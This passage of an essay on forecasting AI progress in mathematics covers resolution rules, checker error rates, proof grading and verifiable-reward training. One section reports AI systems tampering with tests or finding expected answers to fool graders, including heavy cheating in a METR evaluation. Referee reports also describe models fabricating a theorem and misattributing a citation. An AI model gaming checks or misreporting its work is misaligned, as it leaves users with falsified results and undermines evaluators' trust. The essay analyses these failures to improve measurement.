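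Drugs are hard to classify because companies do not fully disclose how they find them. The Forecasting Research Institute's staff plan to read each company's account and look for a significant use of AI. If they can't decide, they will ask at least five outside experts.

### Expert panels

A panel of judges suits a target that people can recognise but can't define beforehand. The judges see the actual result, so the question writer doesn't have to foresee every case. The majority vote also reduces the effect of any one eccentric judge.

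A panel's verdict is more reliable when the case is clear. Suppose each of five experts independently has a 90% chance of saying that AI's contribution was substantial. The majority will say so 99% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, the majority will say so 68% of the time, and two separately chosen panels will reach opposite verdicts 43% of the time, so a forecaster in a close case is partly predicting who will be on the panel.

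Real experts are less independent than this. Five specialists in one small field read the same commentary and often know one another, so their answers may amount to only two or three separate opinions. They may also share an interest in the answer, for instance if they want their field to look difficult. A larger panel doesn't remove a shared bias. Publishing the panel's instructions with a few worked examples helps more, because forecasters and judges then start from the same understanding.

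### Bundles of indicators

A question writer can replace one vague event, which judges would have to interpret, with several precise ones. For "AI does original mathematical research", the list might include a paper without human authors in a leading journal, a conjecture by an AI system that at least 50 later papers cite, and a survey in which most mathematicians say that AI has changed the questions they work on. If a forecaster gives these events chances of 60%, 20% and 10%, the simple average is 30%.

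That 30% is an average, not the probability of a particular event. The forecaster might think the three events will happen together or not at all, or that each depends on separate causes, and the average would be the same. The index also depends on the weights, so giving the journal paper 60% of the weight and the others 20% each raises it to 42% without any change in the forecaster's beliefs. Sempere objects that sets of very similar questions can be dull to forecast, and doubts that any bundle can precisely define a concept such as "disempowering humanity".

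An index is still useful for tracking change. If it rises from 30% to 50% in a year with the same events and weights, the forecaster can trace the rise to particular events on the list.

### Conditional questions

A conditional question, which asks how likely one event is if another happens, could have separated the mathematics from the administration in the LEAP question. One forecaster might give a 50% chance that a suitable proof appears in time, and an 80% chance that Clay reports a solution by 2030 if it does. Another might give 80% and 50%. Both would answer 40% to the combined question, although they disagree strongly about AI. Asking about the two parts separately would show the disagreement.

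Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never comes true, so forecasters have little reason to think hard about unlikely conditions. Readers also tend to mistake a conditional forecast for a claim about cause and effect. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and governments restrict AI training in 80% of the fast cases but only 20% of the slow ones. The table gives the chance that AI solves another Millennium problem.

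| | With restrictions | Without restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 50% | 60% |
| Slow progress | 10% | 20% |
| Correct conditional forecast | 42% | 28% |

Restrictions lower the chance by ten points whether progress is fast or slow, yet the correct forecast is higher with restrictions than without them because restrictions are a sign of fast progress. A minister who read only the bottom row might conclude that restricting AI helps it to solve problems. The question writer could prevent this mistake by also making the forecast conditional on the pace of progress, but each added condition makes it less likely that all the conditions will be met and the forecast can be scored.

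### Reciprocal scoring

Some questions will not have an answer for decades, or ever. In 2021 Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues proposed scoring forecasts on such questions against other forecasts, a method they called reciprocal scoring. The organisers form two groups of skilled forecasters and prevent the groups from communicating with each other. Members of each group predict the other group's median forecast, and those who come closest get the best scores.

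Suppose the question is whether AI will have advanced human understanding of the primes by 2040, and the second group's median is 30%. Measured against that median, a first-group member's prediction of 35% has a squared error of 0.0025, and a prediction of 60% has a squared error of 0.09. The organisers can calculate both on the day the forecasts close. The method assumes that forecasters can best guess what careful people will conclude by studying the evidence carefully themselves.

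This method works badly for forecasters who know something the others don't. A mathematician might have seen an unreleased model at work in August 2026 and believed that an AI proof of a Millennium problem was 50% likely within a year. If she expected the other group to rely on the historical rate and answer 4%, her best answer was also 4%. If she had answered 50% and the group had answered 4%, she would have received an error of 0.21, a penalty for reporting what she knew.

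Two groups can also agree because they share a mistake. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave almost identical median answers to the Millennium question for 2030, about 20% each, so each median would have predicted the other very well whether or not 20% was sensible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. Reciprocal scoring is therefore safest when organisers also ask questions whose answers will become known, which can show whether both groups err in the same direction.

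Sempere describes a related approach in which forecasters predict what another group will say a year later. The delay gives the second group time to see new evidence, so the approach can reward early insight. But it creates more work for the organisers and adds another step between the forecast and the event.

### Peer-prediction scoring

Peer prediction scores people's answers by comparing them with other people's answers, with the aim of making honesty pay. A well-known version is the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and also predict what share of the group will give each answer. Part of the score for an answer is

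ln(x/y),

where x is the share of people who actually gave it and y is the average share they predicted, using a geometric mean. An answer does well if it is more common than people expected. The rest of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

Suppose organisers ask a large group of mathematicians whether the Riemann proof contains a new theory. The mathematicians predict that 25% of the group will say yes, but 40% do. Yes then scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and no scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, so yes wins even though 60% said no.

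People have an incentive to be honest because they treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A mathematician who sees a new theory in the proof has some reason to think others will see it too, so she expects "yes" to be more common than the doubters predict. Her honest answer is therefore the one she should expect to be surprisingly common.

This argument holds only if the group is large and its members start from similar assumptions and don't coordinate their answers. Even then, the method rewards people for saying what they think, which may be wrong. If no mathematician has yet understood the proof, it will collect sincere guesses. It suits questions about opinion and judgement better than questions about what AI will be able to do.

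### When a vote share becomes a probability

LEAP settles some of its questions by polling its own panel later. For example, it asked what share of its experts would agree, at the end of 2030, that hallucination, weak long-term memory and other faults still seriously limited AI systems. Another question of this kind led to a mistake in the published report.

Forecasters read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would say in December 2030 that each one best matched reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The report presented this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would best match reality.

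A predicted share of votes differs from a probability, because two forecasters can predict the same share while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. Suppose one forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 75% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. That forecaster's average predicted share is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 10%, or 23%. A second forecaster gives rapid progress only a 5% chance but thinks the panel is easily impressed, and expects 80% to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The average is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20%, which is also 23%. Their answers are identical, although the first forecaster considers rapid progress four times as likely as the second does.

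The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP used squared error, under which the best answer is the average share. If the rule had used the absolute difference between forecast and result, the best answer would have been the median share, which is 10% for the first forecaster and 20% for the second. Few people are likely to have worked this out during a long survey in which this question alone took up three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster later said he had answered as if the question were about the probability of each scenario.

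Critics explained the difference to the Forecasting Research Institute, which corrected the report. It now says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction describes the question accurately, but we still can't tell which question each person thought they were answering, so the 23% remains hard to interpret.

The institute chose this design because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. In that case nobody could score a direct forecast, but anyone could count votes. The design also lets forecasters with fixed opinions predict what the rest of the panel will think without giving up their own view. The institute added that the mistake had no large effect on the report's main findings, which rested on many other questions.

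These are good reasons to ask about the vote, but the survey could first have asked for the probability that progress would be rapid, and then for the probability that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice. Readers could have used the first answer to learn what experts believed in 2025, and the institute could have used the second to score the experts' forecasts in 2030.

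## Checking claimed successes and correcting for the checker's errors

Even with the best resolution rule, the person or program applying it will sometimes make mistakes. A few mistakes hardly matter when AI systems usually succeed, but when success is rare, most of the recorded successes can be misjudged failures.

### Small error rates and smaller success rates

Three rates determine how far a forecaster can trust a record of successes. The true success rate π is the share of an AI system's answers that are right. The sensitivity s is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and the false-positive rate f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

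πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 2% are right (π), and the checker accepts 90% of right answers (s) and 5% of wrong ones (f). The checker then accepts 18 of the 20 right answers and 49 of the 980 wrong ones. The measured success rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and only 18 of the 67 accepted answers, or 27%, are right.

The next table keeps the same checker and changes only the true success rate.

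| True success rate | Measured success rate | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |

A system whose true success rate rose from 0.1% to 2% would succeed twenty times as often, but its measured rate would rise by less than two percentage points. A forecaster could easily dismiss that increase as noise.

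Repeated attempts make a false success more likely. If a system tries an impossible problem 50 times, and the checker has an independent 5% chance of accepting each wrong answer, the checker has a 92% chance of accepting at least one. This is a good reason for Adamczewski and Bloom to require Lean proofs in their benchmark of open Erdős problems, where GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 in the original run. A checker with a 5% false-positive rate would be expected to accept about three of Astra's 66 failures, more than the two real solutions.

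### Correcting the measured rate

The measured rate m is πs + (1 − π)f, which equals f + π(s − f). Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (m − f)/(s − f).

In the example, (6.7 − 5)/(90 − 5) recovers the true rate of 2%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction fails if f, the share of wrong answers the checker accepts, changes and nobody notices. Suppose the true success rate stays at 2%, but the system learns to write more persuasive wrong answers and f rises from 5% to 8%. The measured rate rises from 6.7% to 9.6%, and a forecaster who still corrects with the old f gets 5.5%. That estimate is almost three times the true rate, though the system solves no more problems than before. When a benchmark's designers improve the checker, real progress can look like a decline. If the true rate doubles to 4% while f falls from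 5% to 1%, the measured rate drops from 6.7% to 4.6%.

Even with a stable checker, the forecaster needs to know f very precisely. If the checker accepted five of 100 wrong answers in a test, the 95% interval for f would run from about 1.6% to 11.3%. The corrected success rate would be 5.8% if f were 1.6%, but it would fall slightly below zero, which is impossible, if f were 7%.

It is usually better to have experts examine the accepted answers. In 500 attempts with the original rates, the checker would accept about 34 answers, and experts would find nine of them right. The interval for nine in 500 is 0.8% to 3.4%, and dividing by the sensitivity raises it to roughly 0.9% to 3.8%. The forecaster no longer needs to know f, because the experts have removed the false acceptances, but still needs the sensitivity, because nobody has read the answers that the checker rejected.

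### Erdős problems that were already solved

A checker can also verify a proof correctly but mistake it for a new result. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. He had in effect relied on the "open" label on Thomas Bloom's website to establish that the solutions were new. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing, and that Weil deleted his post.

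*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), published the next month, described the work accurately. It lists ten problems for which searches had found published solutions and ten more for which the literature contained notable partial progress. Such searches save work, since mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that somebody had already solved.

Feng and colleagues at Google ran a more systematic search, described in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). They started with 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. An AI system screened the candidate solutions, and human experts then judged whether the remaining ones were correct and new. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the researchers counted 13 problems as addressed. Eight of these already had solutions in the literature. For the other five, the AI had autonomously found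 solutions that seemed to be new.

| Stage | Problems | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed as open and attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Addressed | 13 | 1.9% |
| Already solved in the literature | 8 | 1.1% |
| Apparently new solutions | 5 | 0.7% |

Errors in the label therefore outnumbered the apparent discoveries. Errors in checking the proofs would have distorted the results similarly, because even a 1% false-positive rate on 700 attempts would add about seven wrong solutions.

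Both 1.9% and 0.7% are imperfect estimates of the success rate. The AI screen may have rejected correct solutions before any expert saw them, which would make both figures too low. The 0.7% figure could also fall if someone finds an earlier proof of one of the five. The problems also vary in difficulty, so the rate for the whole list is a poor guide to the famous ones.

### How First Proof grades research problems

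First Proof largely avoids the novelty problem because it uses research questions whose proofs nobody has posted online. The project has run three rounds, with increasingly strict controls.

| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or answers released | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Problems | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
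| Who ran the AI systems | Participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Grading | Informal discussion | 30 referees, four possible verdicts | 30 referees, scores from −1 to 1 |

The first batch shows that an AI system's confidence is a poor check on its proofs. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, publicly available models confidently offered proofs for all ten problems, but only two survived expert review. OpenAI also entered an internal model and first said that at least five of its proofs were probably correct. It later raised this to six, but mathematicians found possible holes in at least one of them. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* explains that people picked the best of a few attempts for some problems, so a success rate based on the chosen answers would have been higher than the rate per attempt.

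For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues ran all four systems themselves, giving each one 24 hours and no human help. Problem authors had first tried their candidate problems on several public models, none of which solved any of the ten eventually selected. Two or three referees then read each solution without knowing which system had written it, because the organisers had replaced the systems' names with random animal names.

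The referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor revisions, ask for major revisions, or reject it. The organisers counted the first two verdicts as passes. If a proof had a mathematical gap, referees were to ask for minor revisions only if they were so sure an expert could fix the gap that they would not need to see the fix.

In the third batch, a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The table combines the results of both graded batches. Several of the systems are harnesses that call an AI model many times and check its work.

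| Batch | System | Main model behind it | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 |
| Second | UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| Second | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| Second | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| Third | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| Third | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| Third | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| Third | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
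| Third | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil's score in the second batch is debatable because errors in OpenAI's service stopped the system from answering problem 6, which both other systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro solved. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* therefore credited the best system with solving "six or seven" problems.

The choice of passing grade matters much more. Across all systems, seven problems in the second batch counted as solved. That total would have been three if only essentially flawless solutions had counted, and nine if solutions needing major revisions had counted too. Many of the solutions needing minor revisions were mathematically correct and mainly lacked citations, so three is too low for a forecaster interested in proofs. Nine is too high, because referees thought an expert would need between two days and a week to repair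 one of the proofs that needed major revisions.

The referees' reports also show why a quick reader would have accepted many of the failed solutions. The solutions often gave the routine steps in great detail but skipped the hard one, calling it standard or citing a paper that didn't contain it. In a failed proof of problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it held only almost everywhere. The missing cases were the whole difficulty, and the referees said a non-expert would have trouble finding the error. In problem 4, the model invented a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who set the problem.

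The third batch introduced negative scores to discourage wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, answering raises a system's score on average only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, declined five problems and got three of the other five right. It solved fewer problems than Astra, but its user would have had only two wrong solutions to find and discard.

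First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch, which implies that ProofCouncil scored seven in June. A forecaster shouldn't treat these gains as a trend. With ten problems, the 95% interval for the success rate is 19% to 81% for a score of five and 35% to 93% for a score of seven. The problems, the permitted length of the human proofs and the scoring also changed between batches.

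OpenAI's model cost $117 to run in June and $36 in October. ProofCouncil, a harness that used Astra, cost $1,888 in October and solved two more problems than Astra did alone. A harness doesn't always help, since MerLean also used Astra and solved three fewer than Astra alone. Humanize, the only system built on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), cost about $2,000, and all of its solutions contained major errors.

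### What a Lean proof settles

Lean brings the false-positive rate for logical steps close to zero, which is why volunteers could certify the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof in about a day. They ran several independently written checkers. If three checkers each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a fault, all three would miss it once in a billion cases.

Extra checkers don't help if the formal statement is wrong, because they will all correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem. This was a small risk for the Riemann Hypothesis, because the volunteers compared the theorem with a statement that experts had already vetted. The risk is much larger for hundreds of obscure conjectures that somebody has recently translated into Lean.

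Wrong translations also tend to be overrepresented among the successes. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, notes that a wrongly formalised conjecture is probably easier to settle than a correct one, for example because a missing condition may allow a trivial counterexample. Suppose 50 of 1,000 formal statements are wrong, and a system settles 60% of those but only 2% of the correct ones. Lean would accept 30 valid proofs about wrong statements and 19 about correct ones, so more than 60% of the accepted proofs would not answer the intended question. *OEIS Open* still considers the benchmark useful for comparing models, since such mistakes seem unlikely to favour one model much over another. That reasoning doesn't apply to forecasts of how many real conjectures AI will settle.

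AI models can help find wrong translations into Lean, but their mistakes overlap. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes an audit of 225 suspicious Lean statements, most of which seem to accept two answers where the original problem has only one. Two models judged whether each statement was faithful to the original. Gemini 3.7 Flash approved 37 statements and a GPT model approved 17. After the researchers told them that Lean accepted two values for a problem with a unique answer, the models reversed their verdicts on all 17 statements that both had approved.

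The models may have conceded because the researchers challenged them, but the challenge also contained good evidence. If all 225 statements were unfaithful, the false-positive rates were 16% for Gemini and 8% for GPT. Gemini had approved all 17 statements that GPT approved, whereas independent errors would have produced only about three shared approvals. Requiring both models to agree therefore removed none of GPT's mistakes.

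The second opinion would have been very valuable if the two checkers' errors had been independent. In the opening example, 27% of the accepted answers were right. Adding a second checker with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would raise this to 87%, but would also reject another tenth of the right answers. A forecaster who uses two checkers should therefore prefer different kinds, such as a model and a mathematician.

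Sometimes the original question is unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how Barreto obtained an AI proof for one reading of a vaguely worded problem. Forum participants then worked out what Erdős had probably meant, and on 5 January 2026 Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to adapt the argument to that version. It succeeded, and the paper calls this the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution known. A forecaster who recorded the first proof as a success would have been a little early, even though the proof passed Lean's check.

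Lean also can't check whether a result is new or important. Problem 397 was among several Erdős problems credited to AI in January 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that it was a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The same notes describe problem 728 as minor and solvable with known methods.

A proof can also have a certificate without anyone understanding it, and no mathematician yet fully understands the Riemann proof. Tao wrote in August that sites such as Bloom's already held dozens of AI-written proofs, many of which experts had yet to vouch for. He added that some submitters admitted they were not qualified to check the proofs they had submitted.

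### Comparing graders

The choice of checker depends on what an error would cost and how many answers need checking. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Checker | Cost of checking | Wrong answers it may accept | Right answers it may reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that compares final answers | Very low | Lucky guesses and faulty reasoning with the right result | Answers that contradict a mistaken key |
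| Lean | Low once somebody has written the formal proof | Proofs of a wrongly translated statement | Proofs that nobody has formalised |
| AI model | Low | Polished arguments with a hidden gap | Varies with the model and the run |
| Expert panel | High | Subtle errors | Proofs too unclear to follow |
| Journal peer review | High, and often takes months | Subtle errors, especially if referees are short of time | Correct work that referees find unimportant |

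AI models are the hardest of these to assess, because the same model can grade the same work differently from one time to the next. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested AI agents on open research problems and had two models grade each submission four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of submissions, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers chose Astra as their judge and used the majority of its four verdicts.

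A judge can be consistent without being accurate, as *Into the Unknown* also warns. One that rejected everything would be perfectly consistent but have a sensitivity of zero. Some of Astra's consistency was of this kind, since it found that no submission met both of the first two requirements. The majority vote removes random variation but keeps any mistake the model makes every time.

Measuring a model's accuracy as a grader requires proofs that experts have already graded, and there are few of them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test from First Proof's second batch, but only 16 proofs were left after exclusions, 13 flawed and three correct. Even if a model graded all 16 correctly, its false-positive rate could be as high as 21% and its sensitivity as low as 37%, by the rule for runs without a failure. At those rates, if the true success rate were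 2%, fewer than 4% of the answers the model accepted would be right.

Some developers have a model compare results with published answers, which is easier than checking proofs. *Continual Graph Memory* used a second model this way to grade its own system on First Proof's third batch, and states that the grades are not reviews of the proofs. Such grades are useful when a problem's answer is a formula, but much less useful when the problem is to prove a given statement, because the question already contains the answer.

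Experts are more reliable, but they take a lot of time. The 30 referees for First Proof's second batch met for two days and read 39 solutions, which is about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, checking one candidate for each of the 700 Erdős problems would take one expert more than four working years, which is why Feng and colleagues had an AI system screen the candidates first.

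Experts also make mistakes, but good procedures can reduce them. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of physics benchmarks in which reviewers had to sketch their own approach before seeing the reference solution, which makes it harder for a plausible but faulty solution to mislead them. Each problem had only one reviewer, though the project team looked over the completed reviews. First Proof's referees sometimes disagreed about a solution. They debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 or ask for major revisions, because it relied on an unproved "fact" that was probably true.

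Journal peer review has the advantage of already existing, and many resolution rules rely on it. Tao expects AI-written proofs to overwhelm it because referees are volunteers. He thinks journals could use AI tools to filter out papers with poor verification or missing citations, but he doesn't believe they can replace human referees. A growing backlog would lower the measured success rate even as the true rate rose, because correct proofs would still be waiting for a referee on the forecast's closing date.

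### Systems that exploit the checker

The correction formula treats the false-positive rate f as a property of the checker, but an AI system can raise f by exploiting the checker's weaknesses. For example, a program that grades software by running tests can accept incorrect code if the AI system tampers with the tests or finds the expected answers. More capable systems may be better at this, so a rate measured on older models may be too low for newer ones.

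In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an extreme case, the model tried to cheat so often that its estimated 50% time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. This 24-fold difference is about 4.6 doublings, which equals 13 months of progress at the fastest doubling time METR has reported (89 days) and more than two and a half years at the long-run doubling time (207 days). The choice of scoring rule therefore changes a forecast more than most disagreements about the trend do.

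Counting cheating as failure is the better choice for a forecaster who wants to know what work people could hand over to the system, because people can't use a falsified result. It may underestimate what the system can do, since the system might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. The higher figure is also less reliable because it is far above 16 hours, the limit up to which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR could narrow the gap between the two figures by fixing the loopholes and rerunning the same tasks to see how many the model can solve without cheating.

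## Why AI improves faster where answers can be checked

Developers use programs that check answers both to train AI models and to grade them. If training works best where a program can easily check answers, a forecaster can rank fields by how easy that checking is, including fields where no AI system has yet succeeded.

In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes this argument by comparing current AI with the computers of the 1980s. He says that anyone forecasting how those computers would affect jobs should have asked whether a programmer could write down rules for the work, as with typing or bookkeeping. For current AI, he would ask whether a system can practise the work. It can if it can start again after a failure, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic score for each one. On other tasks, AI has to improve by generalising from what it has practised or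 by imitating people, which he expects to work less well.

### Training against a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. Developers already trained chatbots with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The new method kept the objective but replaced the reward model with a program that checks answers.

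The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a large training run of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program compared the final answers to mathematics problems with the known ones, and ran computer code against a set of tests. Leaving aside a reward for correct formatting, each answer earned a reward r of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training software then calculated each answer's advantage,

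A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation),

using the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If four answers are right, each of them has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. The software adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely, then moves on to new questions.

Although nobody showed the model how to reason through the problems during this run, its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

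The run produced about 5.3 million answers, 512 in each of 10,400 steps. A person who spent one minute checking each answer would need about 44 working years. First Proof's referees spent about a day and a half of expert time on each solution, and at that rate the checking would take roughly 32,000 working years.

Easily checked answers do not help if the model never succeeds. If a model answers a question 16 times and is wrong every time, all the answers earn the same reward, so it learns nothing from the question. With a success rate of one in a thousand, this happens 98% of the time. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that one training method, DAPO, drops such questions. Developers therefore also need easier problems that lead up to the hard ones.

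A checker also lets a system make many attempts at one problem and keep whichever passes, as Google's AlphaEvolve does with puzzles such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. Developers can also use a checker to filter training data. They have a model write many solutions, then train the next version only on those that pass. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek built a set of about 800,000 examples partly this way.

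### Wei's conditions

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He gives five conditions, and the table roughly rates four kinds of work against them.

| Condition | Lean proof of a stated conjecture | Software with tests | Drug with a stated effect | New mathematical theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
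| People agree on what a good solution is | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Checking takes seconds | Often | Often | No, years | No, often decades |
| Many solutions can go through the check at once | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The check closely follows quality | Yes, if the statement is right | Partly | Mostly | Unclear |
| The check can rank solutions | No | Partly | Yes | No |

The last condition matters least in practice. Most benchmarks grade each answer only as pass or fail, but averaging over many questions still gives a graded score.

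Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He notes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he adds that benchmarks that are hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so there is little record of how AI would have done on them. The prediction is also difficult to refute because any task AI fails at might not be solvable. Anyone with a computer can check the factors of a 2,000-digit number by multiplying them, but if the factors are two large primes, no known method for ordinary computers can find them in a reasonable time. Ease of checking helps forecasters predict which tasks AI will solve first, but not when it will solve them.

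### Hilton's case for mathematics first

Jacob Hilton, a theoretical alignment researcher, wrote *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* after AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He thought it plausible that for several years around 2030, AI would be vastly superhuman at mathematics but worse than people at most office jobs. He defines "vastly superhuman" as being able to formally prove or disprove a statement within a couple of hours if a human mathematician could have found an informal proof in ten years.

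Hilton argues that AI has usually become superhuman with relatively little research effort wherever supervision was automatic and took few resources, as in board games. He thinks that to reach a superhuman level in mathematics, developers need a way to generate varied problems of gradually increasing difficulty and a reliable way to translate informal mathematics into formal statements and proofs. He considers both achievable.

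Most office work has vague goals, and its results may take months to appear. Developers can collect feedback on such work when a task is valuable enough, but building the infrastructure would take years. Hilton therefore thinks a lag of two to five years or more is plausible. He also extrapolates from AI companies' revenue, which was around 0.01% of world output when he wrote. Two tenfold increases, each taking four years, would raise it to only 1% by 2033.

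OpenAI's October release came close to one part of Hilton's standard. Most of its results needed only a few hours of model thinking, but the results covered less than a tenth of the problems OpenAI had tried. Nobody knows how many of the remaining problems a mathematician could have solved in ten years, so the release can't show how close the model was to the standard.

Hilton deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. One commenter replied that Hilton's conclusion may depend heavily on this exclusion. AI that was superhuman at everything easy to check could probably do a lot of coding and some small research tasks, and fully automating research engineering might make AI progress three times as fast. The lag could then be much shorter than five years, even if Hilton is right about why it exists.

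The same commenter doubted that formal proofs were necessary, because AI models might learn to check ordinary written proofs reliably. That skill could carry over to easily checked work in other fields. Hilton agreed that formalisation had probably not driven the olympiad results, but he expected known answers to remain important. Nobody has those answers for mathematics beyond human ability.

### Comparing fields

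METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software. Science questions, contest mathematics and software had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were much shorter and about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. The self-driving horizon doubled only about every 20 months.

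These results only partly support the checking argument. Visual computer tasks are also easy to score, so difficulty of checking can't explain why they lag. OSWorld, one of the benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Humans score about 73% on OSWorld, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best systems scored just over 40% when Epoch AI made the comparison. Self-driving fits the argument better, because a car can't crash repeatedly for practice. But it is a single case, and METR measured it by a different method.

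The comparison also has almost no data from fields where answers are hard to check. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field because they usually take few resources to run and score, which lets developers train models on similar tasks. It suspects people also tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the benchmarks mostly leave out. As of September 2026, METR's tracker still described similar exponential trends at very different levels, and METR expected horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

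A better test compares two measures of the same work, one automatic and one requiring judgement. In METR's study of AI-written code, maintainers' scores seemed to rise more slowly than automatic ones, which weakly supports the idea that AI improves faster where answers can be checked. An earlier METR study found equally fast progress on messy and tidy tasks, but this is only weak evidence against the idea because even the messy tasks were scored automatically. Neither study is large enough to establish how much slower progress is where checking is hard.

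### How much ability carries over

The ranking is useful mainly if training on checkable tasks improves other tasks less. DeepSeek's training stages give some evidence that it does. In the stage that used only rule-based rewards, the AIME score rose from 59% to 74%, while the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, rose only from 50% to 56%. The final stage added rewards from a model of human preferences, and it raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 62% to 88% but the AIME score by less than two points.

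DeepSeek's stages differed in several ways at once, so Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of one small model with the same algorithm on 5,000 questions each, changing only the questions and the reward. The table gives scores in percent. MATH500 contains mathematics problems, HumanEval contains coding tasks, and a model judge compares open-ended answers in the last two tests.

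| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics questions, program checks answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics questions, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat questions, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on math problems with checked answers produced 45% as much gain as training on chat did on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, and 71% as much on Arena-Hard, another. A lot of ability carried over to chat, but more training on checkable questions did not close the gap. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many of these questions, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

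The result in the last row fits poorly with Wei's law. A model that never saw a correct answer in training improved at mathematics almost as much as one whose answers a program had checked. The checker gave a clear advantage only on the hardest competition problems, where the model trained with it scored 14.3% and the other scored 11.7%. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may already encode something about correctness and good reasoning. That information would help less with problems beyond the reward model's ability, so the checker could still be essential at the research frontier.

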